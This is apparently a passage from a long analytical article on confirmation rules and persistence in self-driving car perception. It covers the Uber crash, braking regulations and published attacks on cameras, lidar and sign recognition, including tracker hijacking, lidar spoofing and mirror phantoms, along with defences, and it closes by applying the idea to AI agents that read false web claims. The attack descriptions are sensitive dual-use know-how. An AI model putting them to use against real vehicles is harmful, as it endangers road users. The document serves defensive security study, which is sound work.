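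At 2.5 seconds before the impact, when the software predicted that a bicycle would travel along the next lane, the car still had room to stop. It was about 48 metres from the point of impact, judging by the recorded speeds. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) and had to build up to that gradually. Within those limits, and ignoring any lag in the brakes, the car needed about 42 metres to stop.

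The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. The car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had programmed the software to delay braking for one second in such cases while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or while the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it had added this "action suppression" because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the car had travelled about another 19 metres.

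Even then, the software did not brake hard. Its designers had ruled out maximum braking when it could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. With 0.2 seconds left before impact, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel just before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Neither the lost history nor the one-second suppression was M-of-N confirmation. An M-of-N rule counts detections regardless of how the software classifies the object, so the woman would have been a confirmed object for most of the 5.6 seconds. The reclassifications affected the prediction of her path, but the software still detected an object. The suppression was a timer that started only after the software had predicted a collision. More detections could not shorten it, whereas an M-of-N rule finishes as soon as the Mth detection arrives. The timer does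 serve the same purpose as confirmation, though, and the car travels just as far during a delay of the same length.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention, rather than either mechanism, as the probable cause. It found that she had failed to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to guard against their growing complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In separate findings, it criticised the software's design, including the limits on emergency braking.

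Uber's setup switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever the test software was driving. Uber and Volvo feared that the two systems' radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated its system's response to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The simulated system braked 1.4 seconds before the expected impact. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to get past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h). These results are probably optimistic because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. They still suggest that a system already on sale, whose makers also had to worry about false alarms, could have acted much sooner.

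Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history after reclassifying the object, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking cannot prevent a crash. Uber also left Volvo's braking system on during tests.

### What regulators require

The US standard requires automatic braking at speeds of up to 90 mph (145 km/h). At that speed, a car that waits 0.4 seconds before braking travels another 16 metres. Cars must also avoid hitting other vehicles and pedestrians in a series of tests at increasing speeds. In NHTSA's preliminary tests, 2025 models did not do this consistently at high speed and in low light. Both conditions make waiting for confirmation riskier, because a fast car travels farther per frame and a camera is likely to miss more objects in the dark.

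The standard also tests for false activation. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, from the test-equipment maker 4activeSystems, lists a "pass-through" test in addition to the steel plate test. In the pass-through test, the car drives between two vehicles that are outside its path. Neither test involves a spoofed detection, and waiting for more frames would not help a car pass either one, because the plate and the vehicles are real and keep producing detections. The software has to determine that they do not block the car's path.

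*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the US law firm Nelson Mullins, explains that the September 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts its proposed two-year delay, and that a court challenge to the standard is on hold. The proposal would also give small manufacturers until September 2032 and add a procedure for checking that a braking system can detect its own malfunctions. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the move "an unnecessary delay".

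The dispute is about how well automatic braking performs, since nearly all new cars in the US already have it. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (December 2026) reported that manufacturers had also fitted it to nearly all heavier pickups and vans weighing up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), under a voluntary agreement unrelated to the new deadline.

Many countries outside the US use UN Regulation No. 152, which sets requirements for automatic braking in cars and light vans but lets each country decide whether to make the system mandatory. According to the copy of the text on MarkLines, a car industry information service, false warnings and false braking should not be so common that they encourage drivers to switch the system off. This is a practical reason to tolerate some delay before braking, because the system can't protect anyone while it is off. The driver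 must also be able to override the braking, for example by steering or by pressing the accelerator hard.

The UN rules also include an assessment of false reactions, which regulators revised in an amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020). In 2025, France told the responsible UN working party that its authorities had received hundreds of reports of false braking, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The carmakers' international association replied that drivers can already cancel unwanted braking with the accelerator. The working party agreed to hold a workshop in January 2026, and a new group on automatic braking scheduled its first session for April.

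A further amendment, proposed in 2026, would add bicycle collisions to the regulation's scope, require two deliberate actions to switch the system off, and create special provisions for vehicles with automated driving systems. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* lists no change to the assessment of false reactions.

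## False objects that last long enough to be confirmed

Waiting for several detections leaves a vehicle less distance to brake, and it protects against an attacker only if a false object is hard to sustain. There is some reason to think this is true of radar. In *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks*, Graff and Humphreys (2023) explain that accidental interference is unlikely to persist as a false object, and that an attacker must keep following the target radar precisely. They describe this as difficult and attempt it only in simulation.

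Tests on cameras, lidar and commercial sign recognition suggest that an attack's difficulty depends on its goal. Making a real object disappear is usually hard, because a tracker keeps a confirmed object even when the detector misses it for many frames. This also helps an attacker who creates a false object or pushes a real object's track off course, because the error can remain after the attack ends.

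### Sixty frames to erase a car, three to misplace it

Most early attacks on camera software targeted the detector and ignored the tracker behind it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) examines what an attack would have to do to defeat both. The paper uses settings recommended in earlier research, under which a tracker running at 30 frames a second creates a track after six frames of steady detection (0.2 seconds) and deletes it after 60 frames without a match (2 seconds).

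To erase a car from this tracker's output, an attacker has to make the detector miss it in 60 consecutive frames, so fooling 59 of the 60, or 98.3 percent, is not enough. The best attack that Jia and colleagues knew of worked about 70 percent of the time in road tests at constant speed. If frames were independent, that attack would produce 60 misses in a row about once in two billion attempts. Misses cluster in practice, so the attacker's real odds are better, but the attack still falls far short of what is needed.

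Attacks that suppressed detections for fewer than 60 frames worked in up to about 25 percent of cases. If the car carrying the camera changed direction while the object was missing, the tracker's prediction could be wrong by the time the object reappeared.

The 60-frame figure depends heavily on the settings. Jia and colleagues note that deployed systems often delete tracks sooner, and they also tested a tracker that waits only five frames. A shorter wait before deletion makes real objects easier to erase, but a longer one lets false objects persist. At the recommended settings, a spoofed object that lasts six frames gets a track, which can then survive for 2 seconds after the last false detection, long enough for a car at 60 km/h to travel 33 metres.

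Their second result is less reassuring. They made the detector report a vehicle slightly out of place for a few frames, instead of removing it from the detections. The tracker treated the displacement as movement and gave the track a false velocity. When the attack stopped, the detector reported the vehicle correctly again, but by then the track had moved too far away to match it. The old track could continue in the wrong direction for up to 2 seconds, while the real vehicle needed six new detections before it reappeared in the tracker's output.

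Jia and colleagues call this tracker hijacking. It took two to three altered frames on average and worked nearly every time with three. One altered frame was enough in 30 to 50 percent of cases at two typical settings for how heavily the tracker weights a new detection relative to its own prediction. Parked vehicles were easier to misplace than moving ones. A self-driving car could stop suddenly if a parked vehicle seems to pull out, or keep driving and hit a vehicle ahead that seems to leave the lane.

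M-of-N confirmation doesn't protect against this because the vehicle already has a confirmed track. It even prolongs the problem, since the real vehicle has to be confirmed again.

These results come from 20 video clips, which the researchers picked by hand from a random sample of 100 and altered digitally. The researchers also knew how the detector worked when they designed the attack. The figure of two or three frames counts only frames in which the attack fooled the detector, so it doesn't reflect how hard it would be to fool the detector three times in a row on a real road.

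### Cars that remember road signs

Cars on sale today can keep a sign in memory for much longer than a tracker keeps an object. Wang, Xie and colleagues (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024) tested four 2023 and 2024 models, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. On the roof of a parking structure, they showed each car a stop sign or a speed limit sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the cars still had the sign in memory in every trial, including those with a 60-second gap, while the fourth never did.

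The three cars seem to keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its location, however long that takes. This makes sense for ordinary driving, because a stop sign still applies when a truck blocks the view of it. But it also means that an attack has to work only once to plant a false sign, while an attack that hides a real sign must work at every moment when the car could register it.

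Wang and colleagues put this into a formula. Suppose the approach to a sign consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to register and store what it sees, and an attack works in any one stretch with probability x. Then

P(real sign stays hidden) = xᵐ

P(false sign gets stored) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With five stretches and a 50 percent chance of success in each, hiding a sign succeeds 3 percent of the time and planting a false one succeeds 97 percent of the time. The second figure is the binomial sum for a 1-of-m rule with m = 5. A car may require several matching frames within a stretch, but once it has stored a sign, later frames without that sign do not count against it.

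The researchers then applied a fuller version of the formula, which lets the success rate vary with distance, to attacks from earlier papers. They printed the attack patterns, measured them outdoors against published detectors, and averaged the results over several driving speeds and storage times. The table shows the results for one pair of attacks on stop signs. The first row is for the detector the attacks were designed for, and the second is an average over six others.

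| Detector | Frames in which the real sign is hidden | Real sign stays hidden, with memory | False sign gets stored, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the attacker | 87.1% | 45.1% | 87.6% |
| Six others | 38.9% | 12.4% | 64.2% |

When the researchers judged each frame separately, hiding was the stronger attack, with about three times the success rate of the false sign against the known detector. When they allowed for memory, the false sign became the stronger attack. Another hiding attack worked in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10 percent of frames at 5 to 10 metres. It worked in 56.8 percent of frames on average, but its success rate fell to 6.6 percent with memory.

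The false-sign figures are calculations based on academic detectors, because the team did not try false signs on the four cars. It did test three published attacks for hiding real signs from the cars, in 30 combinations of attack, car and sign type, with three runs each. Twenty-eight combinations failed, although the papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6 percent against unfamiliar detectors. The other two combinations hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs.

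Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. It can't be the only reason, because the one car they fooled had a memory and the car without one resisted every attack they tried on it. Some of the commercial detectors may also respond to the printed patterns differently than the academic ones do.

The formula also assumes that the stretches are independent. A printed sign looks much the same from one stretch to the next, so an attack that works in one is more likely to work in another. This would make hiding a sign easier, and faking one somewhat harder, than the formula predicts. In the car tests, every combination either worked in all three runs or failed in all three, which hints at this dependence.

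If a car keeps detected signs in memory, a defence against false signs has to work during every stretch, whereas a defence against hiding only has to expose the real sign during one. Even a false sign shown for half a second, as in the Tesla billboard test, could therefore have a lasting effect on the car.

### Eight detections out of ten

Unlike a false sign, which can stay in one place, a false vehicle on the road has to move plausibly from frame to frame, or its detections will fall outside the association gate. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether lidar spoofing could meet this requirement.

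They began with the simpler kind of spoofing, which adds false points to the lidar scan without regard to what the camera sees. The attack generally succeeded less than 5 percent of the time against three systems that combine camera and lidar data. A fourth was easier to fool, but nearly 40 percent of its detections were false even without an attack.

The researchers then placed the false points in line with a real vehicle, nearer or farther away. A single camera image doesn't directly show how far away an object is, so the image of the real vehicle appeared to support the false points. They call this a frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region of space where an object seen in the image could be. All eight perception systems they tested were vulnerable, including five that combine camera and lidar.

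In simulations on recorded street scenes, an attacker could use nearly every vehicle between 15 and 40 metres away to support a false object. This result is the attacker's best case, because a vehicle counts if the attack works in at least one of many variations. At 35 metres, the attack could also make about half the real vehicles disappear from the output of most systems. The researchers found false objects easier to produce reliably than disappearances.

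To test whether a tracker would keep following the false objects, they fed the detections five times a second into one with a 99 percent association gate. In one intersection scene, they injected false points ten times over 2 seconds so that a vehicle seemed to accelerate towards the car. The perception software reported a false vehicle in eight of the ten frames, and all eight detections passed the gate. The resulting track predicted a collision in just over a second.

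Those eight detections would also have passed the confirmation rules discussed earlier. With only two misses in ten frames, any five consecutive frames contain at least three hits, which satisfies a 3-of-5 rule. The ten frames must also include three hits in a row, which satisfies the golf cart's 3-of-3 rule. A rule requiring five hits in a row might have rejected the object, depending on when the misses occurred. But at five frames a second, that rule takes at least 0.8 seconds to confirm any object, and a car at 60 km/h travels 13 metres in that time.

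In a second scene, set on a highway, the tracker was already following a real vehicle with high confidence. Five injections over one second made the vehicle seem to pull away, although it was keeping the same distance. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, would then speed up. As in tracker hijacking, the attack exploited a track that the tracker had already established for a real object.

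Hallyburton and colleagues also tested Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. Apollo detected a false object nearby and made an emergency stop in the middle of the lane. The simulator did not let the researchers change sensor data during a drive, so they recorded a drive, added the false points to the recording, ran Apollo on it and replayed the resulting driving commands. The test shows that the false object affected Apollo's braking decision, but not how Apollo would have reacted to new sensor data once the car began to slow.

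The physical evidence is more limited. Using a real lidar and a laser, the team produced steady groups of false points and moved them nearer or farther in a controlled way, but the lidar and the spoofing device both stood still. On the road, an attacker would have to keep the laser aimed at a sensor on a moving car, which the team says has not yet been fully demonstrated.

### What makes attacks harder on the road

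Zhang and colleagues surveyed 121 papers from 2015 to 2025 and identified several obstacles for attackers, including aiming. Weather, lighting and sensor noise all change how a car perceives an attack. Attackers also rarely know which sensors and software the car uses, although many studies assume complete knowledge of the target. As a result, an attack designed offline may cause a different error from the intended one, or cause the intended error in only some frames.

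An attack is even harder when the error has to last. In one study that the survey discusses, researchers tried to make a car mispredict where another vehicle would go, and found it much harder to sustain the error for six frames than to cause it in one. The tracker can partly make up for frames that the attack misses, because it carries a false track through them once the track exists. Under the survey's rules, an attack that fools the detector in fewer than 90 percent of frames gets at most a medium grade for continuity, but tracking can raise the resulting error to the highest grade.

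A false object usually has to be close to make a car brake hard, and close objects are the hardest to fake. A real vehicle at close range returns a dense pattern of lidar points and fills much of the camera image, so a crude imitation stands out. Zhang and colleagues consider it difficult to create a false object within 5 metres of a car with a modern lidar and a robust detector.

An attacker may not need to get that close. If a false vehicle at medium range appears to be heading for the car, the software may predict a collision and brake, as the track in the intersection scene suggests. The survey concludes that tracking and prediction can amplify an error in this way, but only if the attacker controls the false detections precisely and sustains them.

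Small errors can also do damage by interrupting a real track. In a demonstration on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues made software label a nearby car as a motorcycle for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's track and started a new one for the motorcycle. The new track was too short for the software to predict the car's path. Uber's software lost the pedestrian's history in a similar way before the Tempe crash.

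Complete driving systems contain safeguards that research set-ups often omit. Apollo, for example, smooths an object's recorded movement before predicting its path, and may skip the prediction if the object is barely moving. One published attack depends on small errors in a parked car's detected position growing into a large error in its predicted path, but according to the survey, Apollo would not predict a path for that car. Results from a detector and tracker that researchers have connected themselves may therefore overstate the danger to a complete system.

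The largest gap in the evidence concerns cars with several kinds of sensor. Of 59 attacks on object detection or on a vehicle's estimate of its own position, researchers had tested only four against a system that combines sensors. The survey's feasibility assessments are expert judgements based on reading the papers. When 15 specialists reviewed a sample, at least 90 percent rated the analyses correct or largely correct, but only 53 percent were satisfied with how the analyses represented uncertainty.

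### Phantoms made with mirrors

A mirror avoids the problems of aiming and timing a laser, because the car supplies the light. When a lidar pulse hits a mirror, it may bounce to another surface and return by the same route. The lidar calculates position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it records a nonexistent object behind the mirror. Mirror-like surfaces cause accidental false alarms in radar for much the same reason. The false object lasts as long as the car is positioned so that the reflection reaches its sensor, and the attacker does nothing to maintain it.

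In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors costing about $60 in total to create a phantom object. They tested them on a Kia Soul with a roof-mounted lidar, running the open-source self-driving system Autoware. With the smallest set of mirrors, Autoware marked the phantom as an unknown object with low confidence, but still treated it as an obstacle. With larger sets, it labelled the phantom a car, first with 65 percent confidence and then with 74 percent.

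Persistence made the phantom more convincing because Autoware combines lidar returns from many scans to map which areas around the car are occupied. The false returns kept arriving, so the map came to show a solid area about the size of a vehicle.

The researchers then let Autoware drive the car towards a turn at 8 km/h. It stopped for the phantom in every successful run, but this does not give the attack's success rate because it leaves out the unsuccessful runs. Depending on the angle of the mirrors, the phantom appeared well before the turn, partway into it, or only a few metres ahead, in which case the car braked abruptly. In a simulation, a car braked from about 25 km/h to a standstill in roughly a second and the car behind ran into it. The following car used a basic rule for keeping its distance, so the simulation is weak evidence of how often human drivers would crash.

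Mirrors can also hide real objects for longer than a tracker waits before deleting them. In a test with the car standing still, a mirror removed a traffic cone from the lidar data in every arrangement tried. Each run lasted 10 seconds, while the tracker that Jia and colleagues studied deletes an object after 2 seconds without a detection. Their estimate that erasing an object is infeasible applies to attacks that fool a camera's detector some of the time, not to those that physically keep the object's reflections from returning to the sensor.

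Yahia and colleagues tested one family of lidars, in dry weather and at low speed. At higher speeds, a car would have less time to react to a phantom, but the reflection might also reach it for less time. They cite research on laser spoofing at high speed and long distance, but that is a different kind of attack. The detector that labelled the phantom a car used only lidar data, and a camera pointed at the same place would have shown no car.

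## Agreement between sensors and with physics

The mirror phantom lasted because the lidar kept receiving the same false returns, so checking again with that lidar could not have exposed it. A camera might have exposed it, and so might a check of whether the object's behavior was physically possible, such as whether it came from somewhere or just appeared in the middle of an open road.

Persistence, corroboration and physics tests catch different errors, though papers on spoofing often call them all "consistency" checks. Persistence filters out errors that don't last, and corroboration by another kind of sensor filters out errors that affect only one kind. A physics test can catch a false object that lasts and appears in several sensors, if the attacker got some detail of its shape or movement wrong. The association gate already applies a weak version of this test, because it rejects detections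 too far from the predicted position.

### How fusion combines sensors

Fusion means combining data from several sensors. In late fusion, the software looks for objects in each sensor's data separately and then compares the results. In early fusion, it combines the data before looking for objects. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) describes a common version, in which the software finds where each lidar point would appear in the camera image and attaches the visual features from that spot to the point. A neural network then looks for objects in the enriched point cloud. Training determines how much weight the network gives each sensor, and the network doesn't take a vote among them.

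Late fusion does allow a vote, and M-of-N confirmation works across sensors much as it does across frames. Suppose a camera, a radar and a lidar each detect a real pedestrian in 90 percent of frames, each produce a false alarm at a given spot in 5 percent, and have independent errors. The same binomial sum then gives these results for a single frame:

| Rule | False alarms accepted | Pedestrians detected |
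|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 14.3% | 99.9% |
| At least two of three | 0.7% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.01% | 72.9% |

Requiring all three sensors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more than a quarter of pedestrians. It misses even more when conditions are bad for a particular sensor. If the camera and lidar detect nothing in heavy fog, a rule that accepts a detection from any one sensor still detects the pedestrian in 90 percent of frames, but rules that require two or three sensors never do.

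A tracker that keeps a score can combine sensors without a fixed vote by adding the evidence from each to a single total. Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Would Trojans Do?*, point out that one sensor alone can then push a track past the confirmation threshold. With the figures used earlier, a lidar hit adds 2.9 to the score and a camera miss subtracts 2.3, so the score rises by 0.6 in every frame where only the lidar reports the object, and passes the threshold of 4.6 after eight such frames. If the camera normally detects only 70 percent of real objects, each miss subtracts less, and the track passes the threshold in three frames.

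One tested remedy keeps a separate score for each sensor and rejects a track if the scores drift too far apart. The other runs a separate tracker for each sensor and then compares the finished tracks. In this second design, the camera software also estimates each object's distance, which counters the frustum attack.

The tests simulated an attacker who had compromised the lidar itself and could rewrite its data. The researchers used 171 recorded street scenes from two datasets. The first two columns of the table show how often an attack made a scene look more dangerous than it was, as a range across the two datasets. The last column covers one dataset and shows how many more real objects the car lost per frame when the attacker erased an object from the lidar data.

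| Design | False object added | Real object's points moved nearer or farther | Extra objects missed per frame after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 97–100% | 65–67% | 0.49 |
| Ordinary fusion | 36–56% | 57–60% | 0.06 |
| Fusion with separate scores | 22–25% | 35–41% | 0.42 |
| Fusion of separate tracks | 2–3% | 0–1% | 0.43 |

Fusing separate tracks almost eliminated false danger but gave up most of the protection that a second sensor provides when the first one fails. With ordinary fusion, the camera usually kept the erased object in view, but the two stricter designs lost it nearly as often as a car with no camera.

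This happens because adding a false object to the lidar data and erasing a real one both leave one sensor reporting an object that the other doesn't. Both stricter designs assume that the object is fake and drop it. The percentages in the table don't reflect these missed objects, since they count only scenes that wrongly looked dangerous, not those that wrongly looked safe. The design with separate tracks also missed somewhat more real objects when there was no attack.

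### The same false object in two sensors

Fusion with strict agreement works against an attacker who controls one sensor. Khan and Hasan tested what happens when the camera and lidar both receive the same false object. They took 400 street scenes from a public dataset and digitally added a car to half of them and a pedestrian to the other half, 20 to 40 metres ahead and at matching positions in the camera image and the lidar point cloud. The perception software reported the false object in 342 scenes, or 85.5 percent. The rate was 88 percent for cars and 83 percent for pedestrians.

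This shows that the software accepted false data that matched across sensors, but not that it accepted the data because they matched. Khan and Hasan report no comparison in which they changed only the lidar data. Their detector, PointPillars, is a neural network that normally takes only a lidar point cloud as input, and it is easy to fool with lidar points alone. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes an earlier test in which PointPillars reported a fake car in 97.5 percent of frames without camera data. The scenes and distances differed, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but the false camera image may have contributed little to Khan and Hasan's 85.5 percent.

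The study also leaves out most of what would make such an attack difficult. Each scene was a single moment with no tracker, and Khan and Hasan inserted the objects by computer instead of using a projector and a laser. On a road, an attacker would have to keep two false signals aligned as the car moved and the light changed. The researchers name a physical demonstration as the next step.

Even so, the experiment highlights that every cross-sensor check assumes an attacker can't falsify both sources. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) makes a similar point about comparing radio messages from other vehicles with a car's own sensors. The paper suggests either verifying that nobody has tampered with the sensors or using sensors that an attacker would have to compromise separately. Independent errors don't guarantee protection, because one person can deliberately attack both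 a radar and a camera, even though fog rarely affects them in the same way.

### Sensors that are out of step

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues assume that an attack on one sensor gets through fusion only if that sensor dominates the combined result. Experiments with delayed data show how strongly one sensor can dominate. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, the simulated attacker has access to the car's internal network and makes one sensor's data arrive late but appear current. The data are genuine, so the attacker doesn't have to invent an object.

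One system the researchers tested scored 84.1 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure for detecting cars. When the lidar data were one frame old, about a tenth of a second, the score fell to 9.7. The system still had a current camera image showing where the cars were, but it followed the old lidar scan. Delaying the camera by up to five frames made almost no difference to the score.

The measure requires accurate positions, so the fall to 9.7 does not mean the car had gone nearly blind. A vehicle at 60 km/h moves 1.7 metres in a tenth of a second, enough for a detection to count as wrong even though the software has noticed the vehicle. The score was also 9.7 when both sensors were one frame late and so still matched each other. In this system, the damage came from old lidar data, not from disagreement between the sensors.

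Tracking gave the opposite result. In a system that combines detection and tracking, delaying the camera by three frames cut the tracking score from 82.1 to 22.1, while delaying the lidar did little harm. When both were three frames late, the score was 81.3, almost the same as with no delay, so the mismatch between the sensors caused the drop.

The researchers also fed old lidar data to Autoware, the self-driving system from the mirror tests, in a driving simulator. In one run, the car braked for a vehicle that had already passed. In another, the car did not detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. They have not tried the attack on a real vehicle, where network delays vary and an attacker would first need to get into the network and learn its layout.

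Old data are also hard to catch by looking for unnatural objects, because everything in an old scan was once really there. The paper proposes protecting timestamps cryptographically and comparing the sensor data with the car's measured movement.

### Objects without a past

Other defences look for objects that have no history. In one called 3D-TC2 (You et al.), a neural network takes about 20 past lidar scans and predicts an overhead map of the next moment, labelling each small square as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle, other object or background. An ordinary detector also looks for objects in the newest scan. 3D-TC2 places each detected object on the predicted map and raises an alarm if most of the squares beneath it have a different label. A fake car that has just appeared will usually sit on squares labelled background.

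*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to the lidar points themselves, because detectors often draw inaccurate boxes around small objects. The software estimates how each point is moving and shifts the points from ten past scans to where they should be now. It then adds these predicted points to the newest scan and groups all the points into clusters. It removes any cluster that contains a predicted point, because that object also appeared in an earlier scan, and raises an alarm if a large enough cluster remains.

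The table shows how 3D-TC2 and ADoPT performed against fake objects made of up to 200 points. Cho and colleagues ran the comparison, using the attack data from the 3D-TC2 study. PointPillars and SECOND are the detectors used with 3D-TC2, while ADoPT doesn't need a detector.

| Check | Fake cars caught | Fake cyclists caught | Fake pedestrians caught | Clean frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% | 20.7% |
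| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% | 19.6% |
| ADoPT | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% | 4.5% |

The 95 percent for cyclists in the first row is less impressive than it looks. The prediction network gave the right label to fewer than 10 percent of the squares beneath real cyclists, so the check would probably flag many real cyclists too.

ADoPT does much better on small objects and false positives. Against sparser fake cars of up to 64 points, it caught 85.4 percent and flagged 9.3 percent of clean frames. The researchers chose different settings for the dense and sparse attacks to get the best balance in each test, but on the road the type of attack would not be known in advance. Even a false positive rate of 4.5 percent would mean a false alarm about every two seconds for a lidar that scans ten times a second. ADoPT also took 2.1 seconds to process a frame, during which a car at 60 km/h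 travels 35 metres. A faster version took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87 percent of the accuracy.

Both studies tested only fake objects that appear in a single frame, after a history that the attacker has not altered. You and colleagues left attacks over consecutive frames for future work. Cho and colleagues suggest that ADoPT could handle such attacks by deleting fake points from each frame as it detects them, keeping them out of the history, but they did not test this. If the check misses the object once, its points enter the history and can help it pass the check in the next frame. Like M-of-N confirmation, these checks work best against fake objects that appear only briefly.

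*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests fake objects that persist across frames, though it tests detectors rather than these two defences. It adds fake vehicles to recorded lidar data for 32 frames at a time, or about 3.2 seconds, partly because existing laser equipment can sustain an attack for several seconds. In the hardest test with a phantom fixed at one place on the road, the most resistant detector, which looks at one frame at a time, reported the phantom in 32 percent of cases. A detector that combines eight frames reported it in 54 percent. One that combines lidar with a camera reported it in 37 percent, even though the attack changed only the lidar data.

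Detectors that use several frames were better at finding real vehicles that an attack had partly or wholly erased from the lidar data. The researchers then gave one detector an additional memory of where objects should be. This helped slightly against erased objects, but in five of six settings it made the detector more likely to accept a fake object. They suspect the cause is a common training method, in which developers paste copies of real vehicles into other scenes to create more examples. A detector trained this way may learn that inserted vehicles are normal. The benchmark is a simulation, and the researchers say the results still need to be confirmed with real spoofing equipment.

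### Shadows, movement and geometry

A check that flags every new object as suspect would also flag a child who steps out from behind a parked car. Physics can help separate real objects from spoofed ones. Someone running at 3 metres per second moves 30 centimetres between lidar scans, so a real person can suddenly come into view only at the edge of the sensor's range or from behind something. A pedestrian who appears in the middle of an open road, where the previous scan showed only asphalt, fits neither case.

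Solid objects also block light, so a real car leaves a shadow in the point cloud, a region behind it from which no points return. A fake car made of a few hundred points may leave gaps through which the lidar still measures the road behind. Two earlier defences, CARLO and Shadow-Catcher, use this kind of evidence, and You and colleagues cite detection rates of 94.5 and 94 percent for them. But when Cho and colleagues tested CARLO on their own attack data, it caught about half the fake objects and flagged almost half the clean frames, which is no better than guessing. They blame inaccurate boxes around the detected objects, since the software must know exactly where to look for a shadow.

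Movement can also reveal a wrong label. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) compares an object's track with the detector's label. An object labelled as a person but moving like a car fails the test. The check also accounts for the speed of the car carrying the sensors, which makes it much harder to evade. It caught 99 percent of attacks designed to evade it, with a false-positive rate of 5 percent. The check targets mislabelled objects, so a spoofed car that moves like a car would pass.

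*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) checks sensor data against the geometry of the whole scene. It finds distinctive points in successive camera images, works out their positions in space, and predicts where they should appear in the next image if the car's estimate of its own movement is correct. Large errors suggest that some sensor data are false. In tests in a simulator and on a real vehicle, PhyScout detected attacks within 100 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Xu and colleagues also list the contradictions that each kind of attack creates. Hiding an object tends to make it flicker, because the attack works only at some distances and angles. They list a conflict with the surroundings for a phantom object, but no inconsistency over time.

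An attacker can choose where to put a false object but can't control where the car will be in the next frame, what lies behind the object or how the view changes as the car approaches. The attacker can still imitate much of this. The fake vehicles in the *ATLAS* benchmark came from recordings of real ones, adjusted for distance and for anything in front of them. To do the same on a road, an attacker would have to update the false object continuously to match the car's movement.

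## What a repeated observation would be for an AI agent

An attacker who shows a car a false object usually has to keep adjusting it as the car moves for it to stay convincing. A false statement on a web page reads the same on every visit without any adjustment, so waiting for several sightings may protect an agent much less than it protects a car.

### Six premises

The argument for giving an agent M-of-N confirmation rests on six premises:

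1. Honest errors come and go, while real things stay.
2. The agent can match repeated observations to the same thing.
3. The errors in those observations are independent.
4. Each further observation costs the attacker more.
5. Waiting costs less than a wrong action.
6. What the agent confirms is what its action depends on.

If all six premises are true, an agent that waits for three matching observations out of five will rarely act on a false claim, and deceiving it will take a lot of effort. The premises can also fail separately. Two of them failed for the mirror phantom, which did not fade and which the attacker did nothing to maintain.

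Three of the premises raise problems of meaning, copying and authority. Software has to recognise when two differently worded sentences make the same claim, two sources may share a mistake through copying, and being right about a fact does not give a source the authority to direct the agent. The other three premises are that errors fade, that repetition takes the attacker effort and that waiting does little harm. These can be compared with records of how long false content lasts on websites, in software registries and in agents' memories.

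### Frames, gates and hits in text

The table shows the nearest counterparts, using the earlier example of an agent that checks whether a warehouse is open on Saturday.

| Term | In a car | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | One radar update | One fetch of a page, or one tool result |
| Detection | An echo from a certain place | A claim in the text, such as "closed on Saturday" |
| Association gate | The region around the predicted position | A test of whether two claims concern the same warehouse and the same Saturday |
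| Hit | A detection inside the gate | A reading that contains the matching claim |
| Miss | A frame with no detection inside the gate | A reading that does not contain it |

A car's sensors produce frames at a steady rate, but an agent reads something only when it calls a tool, so five readings might span two seconds or five weeks. That time span determines which errors a persistence rule can remove. Five fetches within a minute may filter out a brief server fault, but not a mistake that stays on the page until its owner corrects it at the end of the month.

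A miss is also harder for an agent to interpret. If a radar scans a clear stretch of road and receives no echo, that is evidence that nothing is there. When an agent checks a claim that a business is closed on Saturdays, an M-of-N rule counts both a page that lists Saturday hours and a page that never mentions Saturday as misses, although the first contradicts the claim and the second is no evidence either way.

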